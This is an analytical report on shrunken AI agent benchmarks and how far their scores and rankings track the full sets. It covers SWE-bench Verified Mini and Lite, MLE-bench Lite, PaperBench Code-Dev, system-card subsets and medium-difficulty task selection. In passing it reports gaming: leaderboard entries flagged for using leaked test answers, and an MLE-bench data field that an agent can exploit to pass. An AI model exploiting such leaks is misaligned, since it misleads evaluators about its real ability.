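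Verified Mini has 50 tasks and takes up 5 GB of storage, compared with 130 GB for Verified. *SWE-bench_Verified_mini*, a documentation page for the model-testing toolkit EvalScope, describes the tasks as carefully selected to keep the same distribution of performance, test pass rates and difficulty as Verified. But Kapoor and colleagues, who used Verified Mini for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, call it a random subset.

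The 50 tasks in Verified Mini were not drawn at random from all of Verified. *SWE-Replay* (2026), a paper on making coding agents cheaper to run, lists them, and 25 come from Django and 25 from Sphinx, a documentation tool. Verified has 500 tasks, including 231 from Django and 44 from Sphinx, so the chance that 50 tasks drawn at random would all come from those two projects is about 1 in 10¹⁴.

| Project | Tasks in Verified | Proportional share of 50 | Tasks in Verified Mini |
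|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 23 | 25 |
| Sphinx | 44 | 4 | 25 |
| The other ten | 225 | 23 | 0 |

Storage probably explains the choice. Jimenez and colleagues set up one software environment for each release version of a project, so tasks from neighbouring versions can share most of their files. Each task's name includes its pull request number, and 24 of the 25 Django tasks have numbers between 11790 and 12774, which suggests that they come from a few neighbouring versions. Storage fell 26-fold, while the number of tasks fell tenfold.

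EvalScope's claim could be true of pass rates and difficulty, but it does not cover projects. A subset can match the average difficulty of the full set for the agents its makers looked at and still give the wrong score for an agent that is unusually good or bad at Django or Sphinx. In the original SWE-bench results, for example, when the models were given the files they needed to edit, Claude 2 solved 4.8% of all the tasks and SWE-Llama 13b, a model trained for this work, solved 4.0%. Giving Django and Sphinx equal weight and ignoring the other projects would raise Claude 2's score to 5.9% and lower SWE-Llama's to 3.7%, widening the gap between them from 0.8 points to 2.2.

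Drawing all 50 tasks from two projects also makes them less informative about coding in general. If results within a project had a correlation of 0.1, correcting for clustering with 25 tasks per project would increase the standard error by 84%, making the subset about as informative as 15 independent tasks. Ndzomga's attempts to shrink Verified Mini further start from these 50 tasks, so they can't show how well a smaller subset tracks all of Verified.

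### The same agents on a subset and on the full benchmark

Results from 2024 allow a direct comparison for three pairs of model and scaffold. These scores are far below current ones and are included only to show how they changed with the choice of tasks. The last column is calculated from the two scores, assuming the agent's results on the subset's tasks were the same in both.

| Model and scaffold | Subset | Full SWE-bench | Subset score | Score on the tasks left out |
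|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent | Lite | 12.5% | 18.0% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus, SWE-agent | Lite | 10.5% | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o, Agentless | Verified | 16% | 33.2% | 11% |

Jimenez and colleagues also compared Lite with the full set for six models without an agent scaffold. Each model received files from a search system and wrote a fix in one go. All six scored higher on Lite, though none solved more than 13 of its tasks. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, except that two tied on the full set but not on Lite.

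Lite's selection rules only raised scores, but random selection moved them in both directions. Jimenez and colleagues ran some models on a random quarter of SWE-bench, 574 tasks. When the models were given the right files, Claude 2 scored 4.8% on the full set and 4.0% on the subset, while SWE-Llama 13b scored 4.0% on the full set and 4.5% on the subset.

No single correction would turn Lite scores into full-set scores. GPT-4 Turbo's score on Lite was 1.44 times its full-set score, while Claude 3 Opus's was 1.24 times. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher on both sets, by 2 points on the full set and 5 on Lite.

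The large public leaderboards don't give scores for the same model and setup on both Verified Mini and the full Verified set. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page for the subset, lists GPT-5 at 46% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 72% with the SWE-agent scaffold. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from the model-testing company Vals AI, lists them at 69% and 70% on all 500 tasks, but with a simpler scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. The scaffold and the models' settings could account for much of the difference, so we can't tell from these figures how far Mini shifts a score. Chance also affects scores. Two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 with SWE-agent on the same 50 tasks scored 54% and 68%, though one cost about twice as much as the other, so something besides chance may have differed between them.

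### Why a filter for quality changes the score

Neither Lite's rules nor OpenAI's review used agents' results, but both removed tasks that agents were more likely to fail.

Lite selects tasks with small fixes, which tend to be easier. Brand and Denain report that in Verified the original fix changes an average of 5 lines for tasks rated under 15 minutes, 14 lines for those between 15 minutes and an hour, and 50 lines for those between one and four hours. Lee and colleagues built a model that uses 151 features of a task to predict how often agents fail it. The features describing the size and structure of the fix had the strongest correlation with actual failure rates, at 0.41, while features of the issue text alone had almost none, at 0.05. Lite's limits on the number of files and blocks of changes in a fix therefore probably raised scores much more than its 40-word minimum for the issue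 text did.

OpenAI's review raised scores by removing unfair tasks at every level of difficulty and by removing a larger share of long tasks than of short ones. About 377 of the 1,699 reviewed tasks were estimated to take an hour or more. If OpenAI kept every long task that passed review, as its rule implies, only 45 of them passed, or 12%. About 37% of the shorter tasks passed. A longer fix involves more decisions that the issue may leave open but a test may still enforce, so reviewers have more reasons to reject the task.

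Having fewer long tasks explains only a small part of GPT-4o's rise from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Even if GPT-4o had failed every long task, cutting their share from 22% to 9% would have raised its score only to about 19%. A different mix of shorter tasks may also have contributed. To check whether easier tasks explained the rise, OpenAI compared scores on tasks of similar estimated difficulty, averaged over several scaffolds. Within each difficulty level, scores were higher on Verified than on the original benchmark, but nearly the same on Lite as on the original. Scores on Lite are therefore higher mainly because its tasks are easier, while those on Verified are higher largely because fewer of its tasks reject good solutions.

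For a developer who wants to know the score on all 2,294 tasks, Lite's 5.5-point overestimate for GPT-4 Turbo is an error. When a Verified score differs from the full-set score, the full-set score is less trustworthy, because it counts some correct fixes as failures. OpenAI said that Verified replaced both the original test set and Lite. But OpenAI acknowledged that its filter was strict, and GPT-4o still solved about 11% of the tasks outside Verified, so many of those were solvable. Verified measures how well agents handle clearly described problems with fair tests, and Brand and Denain point out that such problems are a biased sample of the work engineers do.

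The size of the shift also depends on the agent. Vals AI reports each agent's pass rate by estimated task time. On Verified, GPT-5 passed 73% of the tasks under an hour and 27% of the longer ones. If long tasks made up 22% of the benchmark, as they did in the original, GPT-5's score would fall from 69% to about 63%. Claude Opus 5's would fall only from 97% to 96%, because it passed 98% of the shorter tasks and 91% of the longer ones.

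### Flaws that remained, and saturation

The review did not catch every bad task. Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 that 5% to 10% of Verified was flawed. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these had serious flaws, which is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Most had tests that required one particular way of writing the fix or checked for behaviour that the issue did not describe.

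OpenAI considered these 82 tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Claude Opus 5 later failed only 15 tasks in Verified, so it must have passed at least 67 of these 82. Models may have seen the answers in training, since OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. The reviewers may also have underestimated how well a strong model can guess a project's conventions. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

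By September 2026 Verified was also saturated, meaning the best agents passed nearly every task. The top three on Vals AI's leaderboard were Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in first and third place, differ by 4 tasks in 500, or 0.8 points. Each task in a 50-task subset is worth 2 points, so a subset will show either a tie or a gap of at least 2 points. How often a subset ranks the two agents correctly depends on how many failures they share. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same 15 tasks as Claude Opus 5 and 4 more, about two-thirds of random 50-task subsets would contain none of those 4 and show a tie. If the agents had no failures in common, Claude Opus 5 would lead in slightly less than half of the subsets and trail in about 30%.

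Even a run of all 500 tasks may not rank the agents reliably. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, the best and worst runs of the same agent differed by at least 2.2 points, though those agents were weaker and their scores had more room to vary.

Saturation can make a subset look more accurate than before. The standard error of a random 50-task subset is 6.6 points for an agent with a full-set score of 60%, but only 2.3 points for an agent at 97%. The error is smaller because almost every task now has the same result, which also makes the subset very little use for comparing the leading agents.

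## MLE-bench and PaperBench: the smaller versions that developers and laboratories run

Each attempt at an MLE-bench or PaperBench task can occupy a graphics processor (GPU) for hours, because the work includes training models. OpenAI made both benchmarks and released a smaller version of each that is cheaper to run. The smaller MLE-bench keeps 22 of the 75 tasks, while the smaller PaperBench keeps all 20 tasks but leaves out part of the work in each one.

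### What the agents have to do

MLE-bench is built from past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) screened 586 competitions by hand and kept 75. For each one, the agent receives the description and the data, trains a model, and submits a file of predictions. The grader scores the file and compares the score with those of the original human entries. The agent passes if it would have won at least a bronze medal, which means finishing in the top 10% of a competition with 1,000 or more teams, or in the top 40% of one with fewer than 250.

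In each PaperBench task (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), the agent must write code that reproduces the experiments in a research paper from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, without looking at the original code. The grader runs the agent's code on a fresh machine, and a second language model checks the outcome against a rubric that one of the paper's authors helped write. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, which cover whether the code is correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper. The score is a weighted average, so agents can earn partial credit.

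### Processor time and tokens

An MLE-bench attempt lasts up to 24 hours, so one run of all 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours. Hugging Face prices this GPU time at $1.50 an hour, or $2,700, and estimates that the tokens used by OpenAI's o1-preview raise the total to about $5,500. Chan and colleagues recorded 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens per run. At the Claude Sonnet 5.5 prices given earlier, those tokens would cost $405 without caching, which would make the total about $3,100, 87% of it for GPU time.

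A faster model doesn't necessarily shorten the run. AIDE, the scaffold that did best in Chan and colleagues' tests, keeps prompting the model to improve its solution until the run reaches the 24-hour limit or the model has produced 500 candidate solutions.

PaperBench has a much lower minimum cost. With a 12-hour limit, 20 attempts take 240 GPU-hours, or $360 at the same rate. Hugging Face puts a full run at about $9,500, mostly for tokens. Starace and colleagues estimated $400 per paper for o1 and $66 for the grading model, or $9,320 for 20 papers. Cheaper tokens would therefore cut the cost of PaperBench far more than that of MLE-bench.

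Hugging Face concluded that benchmarks in which agents train models can hardly be compressed, and that no general method exists for shrinking them. MLE-bench's public leaderboard lists separate scores for an official subset, so we can check how closely they track scores on the full benchmark.

### MLE-bench Lite against all 75 competitions

Chan and colleagues sorted the competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. They rated 22 Low (under 2 hours), 38 Medium (2 to 10 hours) and 15 High (over 10 hours). MLE-bench Lite consists of the 22 Low competitions.

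A run of MLE-bench Lite takes 528 GPU-hours, so three runs use less GPU time than one run of the full benchmark. The full benchmark's datasets take up 3.3 TB. Lite's take up 158 GB, including 116 GB for one skin cancer competition. Lite covers seven of the benchmark's 15 problem categories.

The code repository for OpenAI's *MLE-bench* includes a leaderboard with 26 entries up to February 2026. OpenAI asks developers to run each competition at least three times and to report each difficulty tier separately. The table shows seven recent entries.

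| Agent | Date | Hours allowed | Low (Lite) | Medium | High | All 75 | Lite minus all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLEvolve | Feb 2026 | 12 | 80.3% | 57.9% | 42.2% | 61.3% | 19.0 |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Dec 2025 | 24 | 75.8% | 57.9% | 40.0% | 59.6% | 16.2 |
| ML-Master 2.0 | Dec 2025 | 24 | 75.8% | 50.9% | 42.2% | 56.4% | 19.3 |
| Leeroo | Dec 2025 | 24 | 68.2% | 44.7% | 40.0% | 50.7% | 17.5 |
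| MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5 | Nov 2025 | 24 | 68.2% | 34.2% | 33.3% | 44.0% | 24.2 |
| MLE-STAR-Pro-1.0 | Nov 2025 | 12 | 66.7% | 25.4% | 31.1% | 38.7% | 28.0 |
| R&D-Agent with GPT-5 | Sep 2025 | 12 | 68.2% | 21.1% | 22.2% | 35.1% | 33.1 |

Developers have submitted 15 entries since September 2025, and OpenAI marks two as having used leaked test answers. The other 13 scored 16 to 33 points higher on MLE-bench Lite than on the full benchmark, averaging 22 points higher.

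Contrary to Hugging Face's conclusion, cutting this benchmark to less than a third of its tasks preserves a rough ranking. For these 13 entries, Spearman's rho between the Lite and full scores is 0.82, and it falls only to 0.78 when Lite is compared with the 53 competitions outside it. Across all 26 entries, whose full scores range from 1.6% to 77.8%, rho is 0.97.

Lite is less reliable for close comparisons. Among the eight lowest-scoring of the 13 entries, rho is only 0.21. Leeroo, MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5 and R&D-Agent each won 45 medals in 66 attempts on Lite. In 159 attempts each at the harder competitions, they won 69, 54 and 34 medals respectively. They therefore tie on Lite, although their full scores differ by up to 16 points.

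#### Why one correction does not fit every agent

The full score is the average of the three tiers, weighted by their numbers of competitions:

full score = (22 × Low + 38 × Medium + 15 × High)/75.

Subtracting this from the Lite score gives

Lite − full = 0.507 × (Low − Medium) + 0.2 × (Low − High).

For R&D-Agent, the gaps of 47.1 and 46.0 points between tiers mean that Lite overstates the full score by 23.9 + 9.2 = 33.1 points. A developer can predict this overstatement only if the gaps stay about the same from one agent to the next.

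The gap between Lite and full-set scores has changed over time. The seven entries from September to November 2025 scored an average of 24.3 points higher on Lite than on the full set, while the six from December onwards scored only 18.9 points higher. If a developer had subtracted 24.3 points from the later entries' Lite scores to estimate their full-set scores, all six estimates would have been too low, by 5.5 points on average. The gap narrowed because the newer agents averaged 11 points higher than the earlier seven on the Low tier but 21 points higher on the Medium tier.

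The difference between Lite and full scores also tends to shrink at both ends of the scale. The weakest entry scored 4.5% on Lite, so its full score of 1.6% could not be far below that. An agent that wins medals in nearly every Low competition can gain little on Lite but can still improve on the other tiers.

A random sample of 22 of the 75 competitions would need no such correction. However, its score would have a standard error of about 9 points for an agent that scores 50% on the full set, and the sample would usually include some of the largest datasets.

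#### Flaws count for more in a small set

OpenAI lists known problems in 11 of the competitions, and five of those are in Lite. In one of the five, a data field reveals the outcome that the agent is supposed to predict. An agent that exploits it gains a pass, which adds 4.5 points to its score on Lite but only 1.3 on the full benchmark. In three others, the best and median human scores are almost the same, so a tiny change in accuracy can decide whether the agent wins a medal. OpenAI has put off fixing these problems until a second version so that existing leaderboard results remain valid.

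### PaperBench Code-Dev: every paper, less of the work

PaperBench Code-Dev asks the agent to write the code for all 20 papers but not to show that the code reproduces their results. The grader checks only the requirements about whether the code looks correct, and doesn't run it. These make up 3,674 of the 8,316 requirements, or 44%. The share ranges from 6% for a paper on training neural networks to solve physics equations to 95% for one on predicting what a language model will forget.

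Agents no longer need a GPU, and grading costs about $10 per paper instead of $66. Starace and colleagues also estimated that attempts would take half as long without the experiments, which would halve their cost to $4,000 for the 20 papers. With grading, a run would cost about $4,200.

With the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark. Starace and colleagues describe the two as weakly correlated. For o1, the correlation was 0.48, so Code-Dev results explain about 23% of the variation in full results. They also fitted a line for converting one score into the other:

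full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 5 points.

For o1's average of 43.4%, the fitted line gives 24.5%, almost exactly its full score. A fitted line of this kind always passes through the average of the data used to fit it, so this match is not evidence that the line works for other agents.

Starace and colleagues reported Code-Dev results only for o1, so the correlation compares one model's results on different papers or attempts. It doesn't show whether Code-Dev would rank several agents in the same order as the full benchmark. An agent that writes plausible code but never gets it to run could do well on Code-Dev, but on the full benchmark, a submission without a working run script can earn credit only for its code. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev as a noisy first indication of the full score.

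### Giving agents less time

Developers can also save money by giving an agent fewer hours on each task. Like Code-Dev, this keeps every task but changes what the benchmark measures. An agent that quickly writes a decent first solution may outscore one that keeps finding improvements when the limit is one hour, but may fall behind it when the limit is 24.

PaperBench's comparison with people shows this effect. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs to attempt four of the papers. At first o1 was ahead, and a one-hour version of the benchmark would have ranked it above the experts. But its score mostly levelled off after an hour, and the participants overtook it after about 24 hours. On the three papers with results at 48 hours, the best human attempts averaged 41.4%, while o1 scored 26.6%.

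PiEvolve has separate MLE-bench leaderboard entries for 12 and 24 hours, both using mainly Gemini 3 Pro. Halving the time lowered its full score from 61.3% to 52.0%. Most of the loss came from the Medium tier, which fell from 58.8% to 45.6%, while Lite fell only from 80.3% to 74.2%. A developer who tested shorter attempts on Lite alone would have underestimated the drop in the full score. Time limits don't affect all agents equally, since MLEvolve matched PiEvolve's 24-hour score in 12 hours.

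Weaker agents lose less when their time or hardware is cut. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4o with AIDE won medals in 8.7% of competitions in 24 hours and 11.8% in 100 hours. Taking away its GPU made no measurable difference (9.1%), and neither did adding a second one (10.2%), which GPT-4o did not appear to use. These results suggest that a developer could have tested GPT-4o without paying for GPUs. The results may not apply to newer agents, which may make better use of the hardware.

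The effect of shortening tasks is harder to check than the effect of dropping them. Researchers can calculate the score on any subset of tasks from old full runs, but they can't tell how shorter attempts would have scored unless someone saved the agent's work along the way. Chan and colleagues graded hourly snapshots for this reason, and Starace and colleagues graded snapshots at five points in a 36-hour run. Even snapshots are an imperfect guide to shorter runs, because an agent that knows it has only one hour may plan differently from one that has a day.

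Some researchers make several cuts at once. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a predefined "lite" subset of Code-Dev and limited attempts to one hour, citing PaperBench's finding that agents improved little after that. This setup covers fewer papers than the full PaperBench, leaves out execution and allows less time. Even with a full PaperBench score for comparison, a developer could not tell how much of the difference between the two scores came from each cut.

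### The versions in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI also reports scores on reduced versions of both benchmarks in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. It uses these scores to judge whether a model could help automate AI research.

In the April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI described PaperBench with all 20 papers, mentioned no subset, and reported scores of 24% for o4-mini and 18% for o3. For the GPT-5 card in August 2025, it used ten of the papers, each needing less than 10 GB of outside data. For MLE-bench, it used 30 competitions that it described as among "the most interesting and diverse" of those under 50 GB and 10 hours. OpenAI didn't explain in the card whether the 10 hours refers to an agent's running time or an engineer's work. In the December 2025 card for GPT-5.2-Codex, it kept the same rules and named the subsets MLE-bench-30 and Paperbench-10.

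Neither of the two later cards compares a subset with the full benchmark, so readers can't tell how much the selection changed the scores. The limit on disk space may have made MLE-bench-30 easier than the full set. Low-complexity competitions average about 7 GB of data and the others about 59 GB, so a 50 GB limit probably removes a larger share of the harder ones. But OpenAI chose 30 of the remaining competitions for interest and variety, which could have made the subset harder again.

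The small number of tasks also makes it hard to compare models with similar scores. GPT-5.2-Codex scored below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on MLE-bench-30 but above it on Paperbench-10. The models may have different strengths, but the reversal could also be due to chance. Even if OpenAI had drawn the 30 competitions at random, an agent that scores 50% on the full MLE-bench would have a standard error of about 7 points on the subset.

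In the July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced its set of tests for AI research ability. It dropped PaperBench and replaced the 30 competitions with MLE-Bench Revised, which has 72 problems drawn from the most informative of the original competitions and new ones from 2025 and 2026. Agents can submit up to three times and see their test scores. OpenAI now ranks each solution against a set of strong AI-generated solutions instead of awarding medals based on human results. Because the tasks, rules and scoring are different, scores on MLE-Bench Revised do not estimate scores on the original MLE-bench.

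The same set of tests includes PostTrainBench Lite, on which an agent has to improve a small language model's performance on a given benchmark. It keeps only 12 combinations of model and benchmark and cuts the time limit for each from ten hours to five, so a run takes at most 60 GPU-hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses this version again and gives no scores from the full PostTrainBench for comparison.

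## Eight agent benchmarks: keeping only tasks of medium difficulty

In March 2026, Ndzomga used published task-by-task results from eight agent benchmarks to test a simple rule of running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed.

The results cover 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has the most agents (101) and scaffolds (23), and each agent attempted all 89 tasks five times. The other seven benchmarks come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard: GAIA, Online Mind2Web, SWE-bench Verified Mini, SciCode, CORE-Bench Hard, TAU-bench Airline, and USACO (307 programming olympiad problems). Each of these seven has results for 13 to 38 agents and only two scaffolds, usually with one attempt per task.

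### Why medium tasks tell agents apart

A task helps to rank two agents only if one passes it and the other fails. If a share *p* of agents passed a task, the probability that two agents picked at random got different results on it is about 2*p*(1 − *p*). This probability is 50% for a task that half the agents passed, 42% at a pass rate of 30% or 70%, and 18% at 10%. A task that every agent fails adds nothing to the ranking, even if it is expensive to run.

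Item response theory leads to the same expression. In the one-parameter model, an agent's chance *p* of passing a task rises with its ability θ at the rate

d*p*/dθ = *p*(1 − *p*).

Two agents whose abilities differ by a small amount δ therefore differ by δ*p*(1 − *p*) in their chance of passing. One attempt scores 1 or 0, with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Squaring the difference in passing chance and dividing by this variance gives δ²*p*(1 − *p*), which measures how clearly one attempt separates the agents. The part that depends on the task, *p*(1 − *p*), is the information. Its maximum is 1/4, and it falls to half of that when *p* is (1 ± √0.5)/2, or 14.6% and 85.4%.

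By this measure, tasks with pass rates from 15% to 85% are worth running. Ndzomga chose a narrower band, 30% to 70%, to remove about half the tasks, and did so before checking how well the remaining tasks ranked agents. In a later check on seven benchmarks, keeping tasks with pass rates of 10% to 90% gave an average rank correlation of about 0.98 but removed only about 30% of the tasks. The 30–70% band gave 0.95 and removed 60%. A band of 45% to 55% removed 90%, but its correlation was lower and varied more between benchmarks.

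### Right order, wrong scores

An agent's score on the medium tasks is not an estimate of its full-set score. The rule keeps tasks with an average pass rate of around 50%, however hard the full benchmark is, so on a hard benchmark almost every agent scores higher on the subset. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, a study of an agent at Meta, She and Lin (2026) give the same warning about any tasks chosen for how informative they are.

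An invented benchmark shows how a subset can rank agents in the right order but fail to predict their scores on the full set. It has 5 easy tasks, 20 medium ones and 25 hard ones, with difficulties of −2, 0 and 3 in the one-parameter model. The results of agents A, B and C, which have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, determine which tasks to keep. On average they pass 85% of the easy tasks, 50% of the medium ones and 6% of the hard ones, so the rule keeps only the 20 medium tasks. Two stronger agents, D and E, with abilities of 3 and 4, are added later. The table gives each agent's expected scores and a prediction from a straight line fitted to A, B and C.

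| Agent | Medium tasks | Full set | Predicted full-set score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 19% | 19% |
| B | 50% | 31% | 32% |
| C | 73% | 45% | 45% |
| D | 95% | 73% | 57% |
| E | 98% | 86% | 58% |

The five agents rank in the same order on the medium tasks as on the full set, so Spearman's rho is 1. Their raw scores on the medium tasks are 8 to 28 points higher than their full-set scores. The line corrects this for A, B and C, but its predictions are 16 points too low for D and 27 too low for E, and R-squared for the five agents is 0.68. D and E earn much of their full-set scores on hard tasks, which the subset leaves out.

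Ndzomga describes the general case with the formula

full-set score ≈ α × subset score + β + remainder.

Dropping tasks changes α and β, and a new scaffold can change them too. The ranking of agents stays the same as long as α is positive and the remainders are smaller than the gaps between agents. Predicting an agent's score also requires the right values of α and β.

### Five tests on held-out agents

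Ndzomga ran five tests to compare several ways of choosing tasks. In each test, Ndzomga chose the tasks using only the calibration agents, then used ridge regression to predict the held-out agents' full-set scores. In the table, "best" is the result of the best method on each benchmark, and "average" is the mean over the methods.

| Held-out agents | Rho, best | Rho, average | R-squared, best | R-squared, average |
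|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, others with the same scaffold used for calibration | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| One agent, all others used for calibration | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| All agents with one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Each later agent, earlier ones used for calibration | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

The best rank correlation (rho) stays between 0.90 and 0.96, while R-squared falls from 0.90 to as low as 0.54. Kendall's tau for the best methods is never below 0.80, so they order at least 90% of agent pairs correctly. Rho and R-squared differ most on Online Mind2Web, where R-squared is negative for agents with a new scaffold although rho stays above 0.90.

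The "best" figures rely on hindsight, because a developer has to pick a method before knowing which one will do best. The medium rule does well without hindsight. Its average rho, excluding SciCode, was 0.95 for a single held-out agent, 0.93 for a new scaffold and 0.95 for later agents.

Ndzomga attributes the fall in R-squared to new scaffolds and later agents, but the table only partly supports this. The lowest value comes from the random split, in which the held-out agents are drawn from the same mix as the others. The small number of held-out agents probably explains much of the fall. A fifth of USACO's 13 agents is only two or three, and R-squared can be very low when their scores happen to be similar. Ndzomga does not report score errors in percentage points, which would have shown how far off the predictions were.

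#### Why a new scaffold rarely changes the order

Ndzomga suggests that a scaffold can narrow the gap between a weak model and a much stronger one but can rarely close it. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tested this idea by splitting the differences in ability between agents into parts due to the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing of the two. In 143 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model accounted for 88% of the variance, the scaffold for 8% and the pairing for 4%. On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut found 15 cases in which two models had both run in the same two scaffolds. In two of these cases, the order of the models reversed between scaffolds, and the gap was small both times.

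These shares depend on which models are in the group. The model's share will be large on a leaderboard with both very weak and very strong models, but two leading models may differ by less than a good scaffold adds. The pairing of model and scaffold can also matter a great deal in single cases. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with a scaffold from the software company EPAM. GPT-4o scored only 26% with that scaffold but 38% to 39% with two others.

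### Medium tasks against other choices

Every other method in the comparison had to choose the same number of tasks as the medium rule. The table gives the average rho over the tests. The random column averages 100 draws, and the last column gives the worst and best draws in any test.

| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Medium | Easiest | Greedy | Stratified | Random | Random, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
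| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.962 to 0.991 |
| GAIA | 77 of 165 | 0.946 | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.930 | 0.938 | 0.872 to 0.987 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 20 of 50 | 0.920 | 0.922 | 0.881 | 0.902 | 0.903 | 0.695 to 0.977 |
| USACO | 81 of 307 | 0.938 | 0.861 | 0.886 | 0.914 | 0.924 | 0.700 to 0.995 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 27 of 50 | 0.944 | 0.920 | 0.834 | 0.874 | 0.860 | 0.708 to 0.957 |
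| CORE-Bench Hard | 14 of 45 | 0.901 | 0.896 | 0.869 | 0.741 | 0.780 | 0.588 to 0.910 |
| Online Mind2Web | 86 of 300 | 0.921 | 0.913 | 0.612 | 0.798 | 0.808 | 0.543 to 0.962 |
| SciCode | 4 of 65 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.753 | – | 0.364 | −0.189 to 0.734 |

Keeping only tasks of medium difficulty works best on five of the eight benchmarks. Without SciCode, this rule's average agreement with the full set is 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the easiest tasks, 0.88 for random and stratified selection, and 0.86 for greedy selection. Any subset agrees with the full set partly because its tasks are also in the full set, so random selection is the baseline, and the medium-difficulty rule improves on it by about 0.05.

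Nearly all of that gain comes from three benchmarks, TAU-bench Airline, CORE-Bench Hard and Online Mind2Web, where the medium tasks beat the average random subset by 0.08 to 0.12. On the other four, the gain is 0.017 or less, and on Terminal-Bench there is none. The three benchmarks that gain most also have the lowest average correlation between success on different tasks, at 0.03 to 0.10, compared with 0.15 to 0.30 on the other four. When tasks overlap heavily in what they measure, almost any 40% of them will rank the agents well.

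Terminal-Bench matters most for testing how the medium rule handles new scaffolds, because it is the only one of the eight benchmarks with more than two scaffolds. On the others except USACO, the test consists of calibrating on one scaffold and predicting scores on the other. USACO can't be used even for this, because all but one of its agents use the same scaffold. The evidence that the medium rule works better than random choice on new scaffolds therefore comes from benchmarks with very few scaffolds.

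Ndzomga argues against random choice because a developer draws only one subset and may be unlucky. On Verified Mini, rho for random subsets ranged from 0.695 to 0.977, but those are the extremes from 100 draws in each of several tests, while the medium rule's 0.920 is an average over the tests. The standard deviation between random draws was only 0.026. If the draws are roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of them ranked agents at least as well as the medium tasks did. The medium rule does protect against very bad draws, since its worst result on any benchmark except SciCode was 0.87.

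#### Leaving out the hardest tasks

Choosing the easiest tasks did well because it often selected the same tasks as choosing those of medium difficulty. The two methods chose identical sets on CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode, and their sets overlapped by 95% on Verified Mini and 93% on TAU-bench Airline. Agents failed most tasks on these benchmarks, so the easiest ones were only of medium difficulty. USACO has many tasks that nearly every agent passes, so the overlap was only 14%, and choosing the easiest tasks lowered rho from 0.938 to 0.861.

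Subsets of the hardest tasks had an average rho of 0.64 and an R-squared of −3.36. Ndzomga concludes that leaving out the hardest tasks matters more than which of the other tasks a subset includes. When almost every agent fails a task, the few passes may be due more to luck than to ability, especially if each agent gets only one attempt.

Ndzomga also ranks stratified sampling, which drew tasks evenly from ten levels of difficulty, above random choice. That ranking depends on SciCode, which lowers the average for random choice but has no result for stratified sampling. Random choice did slightly better than stratified sampling on six of the other seven benchmarks. She and Lin found that tasks spread across difficulty levels beat random ones, but they could estimate difficulty from 287 earlier runs of one agent.

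Greedy selection was the best method on Terminal-Bench, which had 101 agents, but by far the worst on Online Mind2Web, which had 22. Fitted models also do poorly with few agents. When Aggarwal and colleagues chose 32 OSWorld tasks using only eight calibration agents, a method based on item response theory had an average score error of 8.1 points, compared with 5.9 for random choice.

The medium rule needs only a pass rate for each task, but a small group of agents gives only a rough estimate of it. If a task's true pass rate is 80%, the share of 13 agents that pass it falls between 30% and 70% about a quarter of the time, and the rule then keeps the task by mistake. Ndzomga argues that such mistakes do little harm, and the formula supports this, since a task with an 80% pass rate still gives 64% of the maximum information.

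#### SciCode: almost nothing in the middle

The rule fails on SciCode, where only 4 of the 65 tasks have pass rates between 30% and 70%. The benchmark is too hard for the agents on the leaderboard. Princeton University lists a top score of 9.2%, or 6 tasks. With four tasks, an agent can get only five different scores, so many of the 24 agents must tie. Ndzomga left SciCode out of the main results for the rule. A developer can spot this problem before relying on the subset by counting the tasks in that range.

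### What the rule saves and what it costs to start

When it uses pass rates from all available agents, the rule removes 44% to 70% of tasks on the seven benchmarks where it works. The savings are for one run at the median cost, and Terminal-Bench does not publish costs.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Medium tasks | Removed | Saving per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 56% | – |
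| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 50% | $70 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 21 | 58% | $95 |
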